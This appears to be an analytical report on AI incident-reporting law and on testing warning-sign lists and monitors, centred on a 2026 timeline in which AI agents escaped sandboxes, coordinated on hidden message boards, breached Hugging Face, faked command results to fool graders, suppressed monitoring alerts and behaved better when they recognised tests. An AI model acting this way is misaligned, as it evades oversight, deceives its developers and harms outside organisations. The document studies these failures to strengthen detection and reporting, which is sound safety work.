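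OpenAI might still owe a report on either of two grounds. First, it was testing several models at the time, and if one already on the EU market took part in the breach, OpenAI could have to report that model's role. Second, under Recital 97, one of the Act's explanatory notes, a model counts as on the market once its developer builds it into a product it sells. The recital makes an exception for purely internal uses that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A model that breaks into another company's servers arguably does affect people's rights, so the exception may not apply. But recitals only guide how courts read a law, so this second ground is weak.

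The American laws are clearer. SB 53 defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, so a model counts even if nobody outside the company uses it. Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. New York has a similar rule, but its law covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state, so it may not apply to a model that a company builds and runs entirely elsewhere.

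Even so, SB 53 may not have required a report on the July breach. According to The Next Web, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. No one has reported a death, an injury or damage close to $1 billion, so only the deception trigger could apply.

METR and Redwood Research found that the agents had evaded automated security checks at both companies. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability, not whether they would deceive their developer, so the exception for tests probably doesn't apply. It is less clear whether evading an automated check counts as deceiving the developer, and whether the breach showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. There is a good case that it did, since the agents also gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure. But a developer could conclude the opposite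 in good faith, which is a serious weakness in a law meant to ensure that the government learns of events like this one.

### What companies have disclosed so far

The public can't tell whether OpenAI or any other developer has filed an incident report under SB 53. The law exempts these reports from California's public records law, and the state's annual summaries don't start until 1 January 2027. New York's start a year later. California's summaries will be anonymised and will combine incidents, so they may not show which company had a problem or how quickly it reported it. A count of zero could mean that there were no serious incidents, that some occurred but fell outside the law's definition, or that developers didn't report them.

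Most of what the public knows therefore comes from voluntary disclosure, often under pressure. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki. According to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*, company officials knew about the takeover but did not disclose it, and OpenAI later explained that it was not a security incident and resembled behaviour the company had already reported. OpenAI then said it would write criteria for unauthorised activity that falls short of a breach.

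OpenAI published the result on 16 September 2026 in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with reports on six cases. Any employee can flag a case. Senior safety and alignment leaders then decide whether to investigate it further, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. The framework allows OpenAI to disclose a case before it finishes investigating.

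In the earliest of the six cases, from October 2025, OpenAI was testing whether a model could cite public data. The model couldn't find what it needed, so it uploaded a file to a hosting service and tried to cite that. In April 2026, agents told to use only local files put some on the public internet to share them. In another case, during training, an unreleased model passed on instructions to ignore OpenAI's rules and conceal cheating.

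As described, none of these cases involved a death, an injury or large damage, so the harm-based triggers would have missed all of them. The instructions to conceal cheating come closest to SB 53's deception trigger, but it isn't obvious that they raised the risk of a catastrophe. OpenAI's framework is more useful than the statutes for learning about early signs like these.

Its main weakness is that OpenAI chooses what to publish. The company acknowledged that the six reports did not cover every known case or show how often misalignment occurs. It plans to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers and regulators, which would make omissions easier to spot.

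OpenAI is also working on ways to report incidents to the US government. California can accept compliance with a federal standard in place of its own reporting rules if that standard is at least as strict. New York can do the same, but developers must send its office a copy of each report.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. Reuters called it the first lawsuit by a state over the cyberattacks. Press accounts describe claims under consumer-protection and public-nuisance law but don't mention SB 53.

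In its consumer-protection claim, California alleges that OpenAI broke the state's ban on "unfair" and "fraudulent" business practices by misleading people about how safely it tested its models. In its nuisance claim, the state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public and interfered with Californians' use of their property by disrupting local organisations and services. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that the state considers the July breach "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI allegedly knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

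Bonta's office said the full extent of the problem is unknown because OpenAI has not answered detailed questions about such attacks. No court has tested any of these claims. Bonta's figure of 80 known incidents is hard to assess without knowing how the state counted, since uploading one file and breaking into Hugging Face could each count as one incident.

OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appeared to single it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" since July and pointed to its technical reports, stronger safeguards and disclosure framework (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

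The older laws give the state some advantages. It doesn't have to show that anyone died or that the damage exceeded $1 billion. It can also ask a judge to order OpenAI to change how it develops and tests its models and to give up profits from risky practices. Under SB 53, the penalty for failing to report is at most $1 million per violation.

The suit may also make companies more reluctant to disclose problems. Bonta cited OpenAI's report, from early October, that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If voluntary reports become evidence against the companies that publish them, companies that disclose little will have an advantage. Mandatory reporting would reduce that advantage, but only if the law requires companies to report events like these even if they have not yet caused harm.

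## Testing a red-flag list before relying on it

A company can meet every reporting duty in force and still have a list of warning signs that misses most failures. Nobody has tested the illustrative list for the hospital tool and the coding agent, although it looks reasonable. The table gives seven ways to test such a list, ordered roughly from the weakest evidence to the strongest.

| Method | What people do | What it can show |
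|---|---|---|
| Expert review | Specialists read the list and look for gaps | Missing signs, vague wording and data that nobody holds |
| Independent rating | Two or more people apply the list separately to the same cases | Whether different people reach the same answer |
| Incident walk-through | Assessors apply the criteria to written accounts of past incidents | Whether the rules lead to escalation once someone knows the facts |
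| Replay test | Engineers run the monitor over the records of a past incident | Whether and when it would have raised an alert |
| Planted faults | Testers insert failures they already know about | Sensitivity to those kinds of failure |
| Silent running | The list runs on live cases, but nobody acts on its flags | False alarms, missed failures and lead time in real conditions |
| Prospective comparison | Researchers fix the list and the outcomes in advance, then compare results with and without it | Whether using the list reduces harm |

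The order is only rough, because 200 well-made planted faults are more informative than a silent month in which nothing goes wrong.

### Expert review and independent ratings

It makes sense to start with expert review because it is quick and can be done before any incidents occur. A doctor reading the illustrative list might notice that it counts missed patients only if they are transferred to intensive care, so it leaves out those who die on the ward. Reviewers can find gaps like this by reading the list, but they can't tell from it whether a sign predicts failure.

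Outside reviewers also depend on what the developer gives them. Redwood Research published a review of one of OpenAI's safety analyses and mostly agreed with it, but discussions with OpenAI staff substantially informed the review. Such a review is a useful check on the reasoning but adds little new evidence. A company will probably learn more by asking reviewers to plan a failure that the list would miss than by asking them to approve the list.

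Independent ratings test whether the wording is clear. Suppose two engineers separately read 100 agent runs, looking for one sign: the agent did far more than its task required. Both flag the same 6 runs, each flags 4 that the other does not, and neither flags the remaining 86. They agree on 92% of runs, which sounds good, but two people who each flagged 10% of runs at random would agree on 82%. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

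κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.56

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The engineers both flagged only 6 of the 14 runs that either of them flagged, so whether a run leads to a review depends heavily on who reads it. The company should rewrite the sign more concretely, for example as "the agent changed files outside the folder named in its task", and repeat the exercise. Even perfect agreement wouldn't make the sign a good one, since two engineers can agree every time about something unrelated to failure.

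### Ten past incidents and eight criteria

According to Gomez and colleagues, nobody had tested escalation criteria for AI against real incidents before their 2026 stress test. They began with 27 candidate dimensions from AI laws, incident databases and the rules of other fields. They required each dimension to matter to the decision, have a precedent elsewhere and be practical to assess with limited information. They kept nine, merged nine into those and dropped nine. They dropped the intent behind an incident, for example, because assessors rarely know it early on. The nine they kept make eight criteria, because the kind of harm and its severity form a single criterion.

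Assessors work through the criteria in order:

1. AI was a cause of the incident.
2. The incident is not in an area that existing law excludes, such as military use.
3. Help with weapons of mass destruction, the theft of a model's weights or a developer's loss of control leads to immediate escalation, whether or not anyone has suffered harm.
4. Incidents that share a root cause within a set period count as one.
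5. The harm is of a recognised kind and reaches at least level 4 on a severity scale of 1 to 5.
6. Containing the incident requires international coordination.
7. Permanent damage in one country affects others.
8. A near miss has revealed a weakness that other systems or countries share.

The framework is meant for deciding what international response, if any, an incident needs. "Escalate" means that countries need to coordinate, "alert" means that they should share information or offer support, and "discard" means that no international response is needed. Of the ten incidents, five were rated "escalate", two "alert" and three "discard".

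| Incident | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| State-sponsored hackers used Anthropic's coding agent for espionage | Escalate | Immediate escalation |
| Users of Grok made sexualised images of people without their consent | Escalate | Severe when grouped |
| A platform for agents left its database exposed | Alert | Near miss |
| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm | Escalate | Severe when grouped |
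| A coding agent publicly targeted a programmer who had rejected its code | Alert | A risk signal without severe harm |
| Indian authorities disrupted an alleged plot to use ricin, a poison | Discard | AI's role unconfirmed |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard | Military use |
| OpenAI allegedly did not alert authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard | AI was not a cause |
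| Russian military intelligence funded influence campaigns that used AI | Escalate | A pattern of irreversible harm across borders |
| A Russian-linked network seeded AI training data with disinformation | Escalate | A pattern of irreversible harm across borders |

Gomez and colleagues found that the criteria worked reliably for sudden, severe incidents in which AI's role was clear. Two of the five escalations are harder to justify. The written rule requires severity level 4, but neither the psychological harm nor the Grok images reached that level in any single category when the team used the scale's numerical descriptions. An assessor who followed the rule strictly might have escalated only three of the ten cases.

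The school shooting is the most useful case for anyone writing a company protocol. OpenAI's systems had flagged the user's violent conversations, and the company allegedly didn't pass the warning on. A red-flag protocol exists to prevent that kind of failure, but the criteria discard the case because AI didn't cause the shooting. That may be the right answer to a question about international coordination, but a company that copied the criteria would need to start with a different question, such as whether it held information that could prevent serious harm.

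The ricin case shows a problem with the order of the criteria. Help with weapons is supposed to lead to immediate escalation, but assessors reach that criterion only after deciding that AI was involved. Assessors can therefore drop a suspected case while investigators are still finding out what happened. Counting "unknown" as a provisional yes for the most dangerous events would fix this, but would cause more false alarms.

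From the exercise and their reading of current rules, Gomez and colleagues identify four design patterns that lead to missed cases:

- *Waiting for confirmed harm.* A developer may see a dangerous event, such as stolen weights, but not what follows from it.
- *Assessing incidents one at a time.* Small harms with a shared cause never add up. The eight criteria group incidents by technical, capability and contextual causes, with different time windows.
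- *Using legal thresholds that nobody can test in practice.* For example, the EU's AI Act refers to serious harm to health, but developers have no scale for measuring how serious a harm is.
- *Looking only for separate events.* This leaves out standing conditions.

The ten incidents don't support all four points equally. The Grok and psychological-harm cases show directly what happens when assessors can't group small harms, and the psychological-harm case also shows that rules about events fit a standing condition badly. But none of the ten was a confirmed case of stolen weights or of help with a weapon, and none tested the wording on health. For those points, the evidence is mainly a close reading of the laws. The eight criteria also depend on identifying separate events, as Gomez and colleagues acknowledge, so they have one of the weaknesses the paper criticises.

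Ten incidents are too few to represent every kind of AI risk, and the two Russian cases overlap, since they share an entry in the AI Incident Database. The same team designed the criteria, chose the incidents and judged the results. The team acknowledges that other assessors might have judged differently and suggests exercises with several groups. Nobody outside the team decided in advance what the right answers were, so the test can't measure sensitivity. It also can't measure the false-alarm rate, because it included no sample of harmless events.

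Hindsight is another difficulty with past incidents. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI said that early signs "could have triggered an earlier response", according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*, but this is much easier to see once the outcome is known. Gomez and colleagues reduced the problem by asking what evidence was available at different times. A stricter test would give outside assessors each file only up to a certain date, with the outcome removed, and mix in files on cases where nothing bad happened.

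Even then, the assessors would start from an account that someone had already written. Government intelligence analysts, journalists and media auditors uncovered the Russian operations, and Gomez and colleagues think that AI companies couldn't have detected the pattern even by pooling all their data. Assessors can use a walk-through to find badly written rules, but not to establish that anyone would have noticed the incident.

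### OpenAI's replay of the July breach

A replay test examines detection, because the monitor has to work from raw records. OpenAI ran its expanded monitoring over the recorded activity of the agents that broke into Hugging Face. In the replay, the monitoring alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they had breached Hugging Face, Business Today reports.

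This is weak evidence by itself. OpenAI ran the replay, and Diario TI notes that there is no published independent validation. OpenAI had also strengthened the monitors after that same incident, so they could have passed because they were fitted to its details. Even without fitting, one success would prove little, because a monitor that catches only half of such incidents would have a 50% chance of catching this one.

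The replay also doesn't measure false alarms. A monitor that flagged every run would have caught the agents even sooner. To find out whether the alert was worth having, OpenAI would need to replay some uneventful weeks at the same settings and count the flags. According to Diario TI, false alarms already prevent the company from keeping its alerts to staff on around the clock for all types of work.

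An alert that had to wait until after a weekend would use up the whole 30 hours. A fixed record also can't show what the agents would have done if someone had intervened. When OpenAI patched the server they were using in July, the agents found another way out within days.

A replay doesn't test whether the monitor would have seen the activity when it happened, because engineers give the monitor the records. The monitor would not have seen the July activity, because OpenAI had no misalignment monitors running on those tests. The outside pilot review by METR and Redwood Research estimated that only about 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*.

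A test on unseen incidents would be far more convincing. An outside group could collect records from several companies, including Anthropic, which has disclosed break-ins by its own models. OpenAI would give the group a frozen version of its monitor to run on those incidents and on ordinary work. This would show whether the monitor detects failures it wasn't designed to catch, and how many false alarms it raises. The result would still be imprecise. A monitor that catches 74% of incidents would catch ten out of ten about 5% of the time, so a perfect score on ten incidents would not rule out a monitor that misses about a quarter of them.

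One event in September comes closer to such a test. During a training run, a model used the internet's address-lookup system to get out of its sandbox. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Unlike a replay, this showed staff responding to a live incident. But people outside OpenAI heard about it partly because the monitors worked. If the monitors had missed a similar escape, OpenAI might have had nothing to disclose, so nobody can tell from a list of successes how often the monitoring fails.

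### Planted faults

Testers can stage incidents instead of waiting for real ones. They might add 50 runs in which an agent does something forbidden and count how many the monitor flags. If it flags 45, its measured sensitivity is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 78% to 97%. A hospital could test its scan-reading program in the same way, using archived head scans in which doctors have confirmed a bleed. It would run them through a copy of the program to keep the test cases out of the live records.

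The 90% applies only to the kinds of fault that the testers planted. People who know the list tend to plant faults that it covers, so someone who hasn't seen it should write at least some of them. Real misbehaviour is also a good source of test cases. OpenAI gives "auditor" agents a lot of computing power to look for ways of making a model misbehave. These agents have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, trying to leave a sandbox to recover lost data, and fabricating replacement records without telling the user. Few test writers would think of the last one. OpenAI also uses failures like these to test whether its safeguards would detect and contain them.

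Testers need to use different faults for tuning and for scoring. OpenAI tests its monitors on simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts as well as recorded incidents. Monitors built on its model GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more than those built on two related models, Terra and Luna. The company acknowledged that part of the advantage came from optimising the monitor's instructions for Sol. It published no detection rates, so outsiders can't tell how well even the best version did.

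Planted faults say nothing about how many flags will be correct in real use, because testers can plant as many as they like.

### Running the list silently and estimating what it missed

In a silent run, the company applies the list to live cases and records the flags, but staff work as though the list didn't exist. After a few months, the company compares the flags with what went wrong. It learns how many false alarms the list produces at the real failure rate, and because nobody acted on the flags, they can't have prevented the failures they were meant to predict. The company should decide beforehand which flags are serious enough that someone must see them during the run, such as one suggesting that a patient is dying or that an agent is breaking into another company's systems.

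A silent run is often too short to include a serious failure. If a system averages two serious failures a year, a three-month run will contain none about 61% of the time.

Comparing the list with what staff notice can also overstate how well it works. An earlier OpenAI monitor identified every incident that employees had reported, according to *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*. But employees report the failures they notice, which are probably easier to detect, so the monitor could still miss failures that nobody noticed.

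The remedy is to check a random sample of the cases that the list did not flag. Suppose a monitor leaves 1,000,000 runs unflagged, and the company does a thorough second check of 5% of them, or 50,000, and finds three failures.

1. Each run in the sample stands for 20 unflagged runs, so three failures imply about 60 missed failures in total.
2. Chance has a large effect on such a small count. Under the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events, a count of three gives a 95% interval of 0.62 to 8.77 for the expected number.
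3. Multiplying by 20 gives a 95% interval of roughly 12 to 175 missed failures.

If the monitor had flagged 140 real failures, its estimated sensitivity would be 140 out of 200, or 70%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 92%. Even if the sample contained no failures, the monitor could still have missed about 60, because a 5% sample would include none of those 60 about 5% of the time.

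This all assumes that the second check misses nothing. If it catches only three-quarters of the failures it examines, the estimate rises from 60 to 80. Even a careful reader can be fooled. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) describes reading runs of Anthropic's Fable 5.2 that an automated grader had marked as cheating. The model's account of its work was so convincing that peralice first suspected bugs in the grader. On closer inspection, peralice found that the numbers the model claimed to use differed from those in its code. A second check based only on the model's summary would have cleared those runs.

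If the three failures in the sample all came from one group of cooperating agents, the interval is too narrow, so it is safer to count incidents than runs.

A larger sample narrows the range slowly. Checking 20% of the runs would take four times the work, and finding 12 failures would also imply a total of 60, with an interval of about 31 to 105. It usually takes less work to sample the riskiest runs more heavily, such as those in which an agent could reach the internet. Each failure is then weighted by the inverse of its sampling rate, so a failure found among runs sampled at 50% counts as two and one found among runs sampled at 1% counts as 100.

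Users' responses can reveal failures that neither check was designed to find. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses a reasoning model to search these responses for unknown kinds of misbehaviour. This works for failures that annoy or surprise users, but a user who believes a false answer won't complain about it.

### Comparing results with and without the list

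Even an accurate list can fail to reduce harm if staff ignore it or respond too late. To find out whether a list reduces harm, researchers have to compare places that use it with places that don't. For example, 20 hospitals could adopt the list in random order, after researchers fix its thresholds and choose which outcomes to measure. If the order weren't random, the most enthusiastic hospitals would go first, and they may have been safer to begin with.

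Testing whether a red-flag list reduces serious AI failures is very hard because they are rare. Suppose 4% of systems have one each year and the list would halve that rate. Researchers would need about 1,140 systems with the list and 1,140 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. No frontier developer has close to that many independent systems. A developer could instead measure something more frequent, such as the time between an agent's first unauthorised action and someone pausing it. This would test whether people respond, though a shorter delay wouldn't prove that there was less harm.

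When a protocol prevents harm, some of the evidence that it works is lost. In a hospital, for example, a patient who recovers because staff responded to an alert can be recorded as a false alarm. Similarly, if staff stop 30 flagged AI runs in a year and none does any harm, they may have prevented anywhere from 0 to 30 break-ins. OpenAI acknowledges that blocking an action limits what it can learn about how the model would have behaved otherwise.

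One option is to copy each stopped run into an isolated environment and let it continue. If 6 of the 30 copies went on to attempt a break-in, about 20% of the flags were correct. This is only an estimate, because an agent may notice that the simulated environment doesn't respond quite as the real one did. A comparison between groups avoids this problem because it can show a lower rate of harm without identifying which failures the list prevented.

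### Whether test scores predict behaviour in use

Thresholds for releasing a model need testing as well. A developer that reviews a model when it fails a safety test assumes that the score helps predict how the model will behave in use. OpenAI has checked this assumption in two ways.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes a way to forecast how often a model will misbehave after release. The researchers took past ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, and had an unreleased OpenAI model write the next reply. An automated grader counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies, then counted the same kinds in real conversations after the model's release. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the figures from real conversations, though they had updated the method after the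 model's release. They also tested the method on three earlier models, whose results they already knew.

Simulation predicted the direction of change better than OpenAI's usual tests, which use difficult prompts that have made models misbehave before. When a misbehavior rate changed by at least half and both methods could make a prediction, simulation was right in 12 of 13 cases and the usual tests in 7. But for GPT-5.4, simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming the new model would misbehave as often as the previous one, partly because many of the rates had barely changed.

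The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training reward that first appeared in GPT-5.1. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. If OpenAI had set a limit of 10 per 100,000, the model would have passed before release and then had a rate more than three times the limit. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which better engineering might fix. The main study left out coding agents, whose tools are harder to simulate.

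Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied agents directly in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, the metagaming study mentioned earlier. All six models respected warnings less often in the test than in similar situations from real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). A model that respected 50% of warnings in the test might therefore respect anywhere from 60% to 87% in use. The test was useful for comparing models, but a threshold based on its raw scores would have raised many false alarms.

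The models' guesses about the test's purpose seem to explain much of the gap. They wrote that someone was evaluating them in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of cases in real use. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in their material, perhaps because they mistook the warning for one of those instructions.

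Hsu and Arnesen then tested the explanation with an experiment. Telling the agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the right or wrong purpose moved its score substantially up or down. They caution that their test cases only approximately matched real ones and that six models are a small sample.

In one environment designed to tempt a model into cheating, peralice added a line saying it was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The cheating rate of Anthropic's Fable 5.2 fell from 34% to 7%, while that of the older Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the effect is real, a test that Fable 5.2 recognises could make it look much safer than it is, which is the opposite of OpenAI's test, where the models looked worse than they were.

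Developers therefore can't correct for test awareness by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. A correction that works for one model may also fail for its successor. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* notes that OpenAI reported more signs of recognising tests in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, and found the newer model better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. A monitor's measured sensitivity can therefore go out of date too. After each major release, a developer should compare test scores with production records again and rerun the planted faults with the new model before relying on the old thresholds.

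## Whether warnings came before harm in the AI incidents of 2026

The breach of Hugging Face is the best case for checking whether warning signs come before harm, because OpenAI has published times for the main events, often to the minute. The agents left their first note for one another about 60 days before they broke in. OpenAI's staff later saw signs of trouble three times, and each time they had at least five days to act.

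### The signs before the Hugging Face breach

In May, OpenAI unintentionally gave some agents tasks during training that were impossible because they depended on files the agents couldn't reach. On 12 May, one agent guessed that another might have the file it needed, so it left a note on a shared server that supplied software packages. Other agents found such notes the next day and added their own, and the server gradually became a message board. By 26 May, agents were also using the server to reach the internet, partly with the help of information others had posted.

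The lead times below run to the early morning of 11 July, when agents first extracted secrets from Hugging Face's production systems.

| Date | Sign | Seen by | Understood as | Passed to | Action | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note for other agents | Nobody at the time, on OpenAI's account | – | Nobody | None | 60 days |
| About 26 May | An agent uses the message board, and agents reach the internet without permission | An internal team | OpenAI doesn't say | Apparently not the leaders who handled the July alert | None reported | 6 weeks |
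| 27 June | A monitoring tool detects scanning of the internal network | On-call staff | Agents in a hacking test using a message board and moving through the network | OpenAI doesn't say | Staff let the test continue | 14 days |
| 4–5 July | The server crashes, a second alert follows, and responders find an unauthorised account | Incident responders | A break-in to one server | Leaders responsible for incident response | Staff revoke the agents' access and rebuild the server | 5 days |
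| 8 July, a day after the restart | Agents reach the internet and start a new message board | Nobody at the time | – | Nobody | None | 3 days |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool detects unusual use of internal accounts | Security staff | Unexpected model behaviour, with no known link to Hugging Face | Hugging Face, on 20 July | Staff stop the tests | None: 8 days late |

The lead times are shorter if we count earlier victims. On 9 July, two days after the restart, agents ran code in a system belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud provider. On 26 May, agents in an unrelated run used other people's exposed access keys to create files on Hugging Face. OpenAI has no evidence that the May incident led to the July breach, but it was a small harm to outsiders at about the time the internal team first noticed something wrong.

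Some warning signs were available before the test started. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. Agents that worked longer on a task were also more likely to join the board. Checking beforehand for tasks that no model had solved would therefore have been an easy way to get an early warning, although OpenAI worked out the connection only afterwards.

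Other signs were in the training records. When OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the main model behind the breach, it found that agents had probed the limits of their environment and shared data through unauthorised channels more often as training went on. OpenAI found these trends with monitors it had improved using what it learned from the incident, so it might not have spotted them in May.

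### Where the chain broke

One team at OpenAI knew in late May that the company's models were reaching the open internet, but the warning didn't reach the leaders who handled the July alert. Those leaders didn't know about the message board or understand what it meant. The Next Web wrote that OpenAI "knew in late May", which doesn't distinguish the team from the leaders.

The review failed on 27 June. The on-call staff's decision may have seemed more reasonable at the time than it does now, because the test requires agents to find and exploit weaknesses, and an alert about network scanning can suggest that the test is working. But nobody had asked the agents to set up a message board. OpenAI is now developing escalation triggers for agents that try to get around boundaries or coordinate without permission. These triggers would have covered the signs in both May and June.

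On 5 July, staff acted quickly but dealt only with the server, not the agents' behaviour. The on-call staff had identified the message board eight days earlier, but the leaders now in charge did not know this. OpenAI then restarted its tests with at least tens of thousands of agents. Restarting with 50 agents and having someone read their messages would have given the company a much better chance of noticing that the behaviour had returned.

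From 8 to 13 July, the failure was in observation, because OpenAI wasn't running its usual behaviour monitors on these tests.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to the separate intrusion into its own systems. Agents began reading 956 stored secrets at 14:43, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert. If the current 30-minute rule had applied, and paging had also taken 30 minutes, staff would have paused the tests by 13:03, 100 minutes before the agents began reading the secrets.

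OpenAI published two assessments of the early signs on 26 August. The full technical report states that some of them "could have triggered an earlier response", but the shorter summary has "should" instead of "could". By using "should", OpenAI concedes that it was at fault for not responding earlier, not only that an earlier response was possible. Sabin and The Next Web both quoted the milder "could" version. The evidence fits "should" better, and the summary lists weak escalation among the causes of the incident.

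### What METR's investigation adds

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which mainly covers 7 to 13 July, shows how much activity there was to notice. Within three hours of the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

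A simple count of new entries on the server would probably have caught agents using part of it as a board. By 19 July, that part held about 20 million entries, and hardly any looked like ordinary requests for software. Heavy traffic from agents had already crashed the server on 4 July, which was a good reason to set a traffic threshold before the restart.

Further evidence came from the agents' written reasoning, in which many recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." A few declined to take part, but ethical doubts rarely changed what agents did.

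None of the agents tried to alert a human. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six cases in which an agent considered it. Some agents thought reporting wasn't their job or saw no way to do it, and others raised their concerns on the message board, where only agents would read them. A developer could give agents a simple way to report a problem to a person and test whether they use it, but shouldn't count on agents to report one another.

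Agents also tried to falsify the record of their actions. They wrongly believed that an automated grader would check their transcripts to see how they had solved each task. About 7% of the transcripts METR reviewed contained at least one faked result from a command. METR saw only small, obvious trials, but it can't rule out subtler ones. OpenAI, by contrast, states in its technical report that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use.

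The two accounts are hard to reconcile. OpenAI may mean that its logs accurately recorded the false results the agents produced. If so, a monitor reading only those logs could still be misled about what a command had done.

METR didn't confirm who at OpenAI saw the early signs. OpenAI's safeguards and internal investigation were outside the scope of METR's investigation, and METR reviewed only one transcript from before 6 July. The first four rows of the table therefore depend almost entirely on OpenAI's account. OpenAI admits several failures but leaves some details out. For example, it doesn't say what the team that noticed the board in May did next.

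METR wants independent investigators to examine serious incidents. According to The Decoder, they would look at which safeguards were active and whether the developer's planned fixes address the root causes. To judge a red-flag protocol, they would also need to know who received each alert and whether that person had the authority to stop the test. Courts may obtain some of this information first. Sabin reports that Alabama has subpoenaed OpenAI, other states have asked it to preserve documents, and California has sued.

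### The September escape and the training pauses

OpenAI responded much faster on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. Monitors flagged the escape within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the run.

This time the monitors were running, the alert reached someone who understood it, and that person's review led to action. OpenAI's new monitoring probably helped. But the case was also easier, because one agent contacting an outside service is simpler to interpret than hundreds of agents in a hacking test. Staff were also likely to take any escape seriously two months after the Hugging Face breach. The alert came after the agent had got out, so it could warn only of what the agent might do next.

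Each of these events led to a pause of some kind.

| Event | What the developer paused |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's server break-in, 5 July | Some evaluations, until 7 July |
| Discovery of OpenAI's role in the Hugging Face breach, 20 July | The hacking test at once, all work with the main model involved from 25 July, and later two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release |
| Anthropic's discovery that its models had broken into outside organisations, disclosed 30 July | Outside cybersecurity evaluations and some riskier training, for several weeks |
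| OpenAI's September escape | The affected run, then other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models |

The reason for OpenAI's broad September pause is disputed. Press Trust of India linked it to the escape of 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to summer incidents in which OpenAI's agents probed US government websites. Both could have contributed.

The signs of 26 May and 27 June led to no pause. The only pause before the Hugging Face breach, on 5 July, ended once staff had repaired the server. The September pause is more encouraging, because OpenAI stopped a wide range of work after an escape with no reported serious harm. A developer can justify a long pause more easily after a breach than after an ambiguous alert, but a pause could do the most good after the alert.

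### Who noticed first in other cases

In other cases from 2026, people often learned of an agent's behaviour weeks or months after it had begun.

| Case | Who noticed first | How long after it began |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | Hugging Face, which cut off the agents on 13 July | 2 days; OpenAI made the connection after 9 |
| Agents' takeover of a German wiki in May | OpenAI, which kept it private; outside researchers found it independently in late August | About 3 months for the outsiders |
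| Three break-ins by Anthropic's models | Anthropic, in a search of past runs | At least 3 months from the earliest test to disclosure |
| OpenAI's September escape | OpenAI's monitors | Within 15 minutes |

DseWiki was a German-language wiki for programmers. OpenAI's agents made more than 15,000 edits to it, sharing ways to cheat on tasks and get around the company's restrictions, according to The Next Web. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale and another researcher found the edits by searching the open web for unauthorised behaviour by agents, without a tip-off or access to OpenAI's systems.

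The edits were therefore a public warning sign two months before the Hugging Face breach. The agents were using the wiki for much the same purpose as the server inside OpenAI. Nobody was responsible for looking for such edits, but a developer could assign someone to search the web for traces of its agents, just as companies search for leaked passwords.

Anthropic found its cases by reviewing 141,000 past runs. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reports that the tests dated back to April and were misconfigured. If each of the three break-ins was a single run, Anthropic's routine 0.2% sample had about a 0.6% chance of including any of them.

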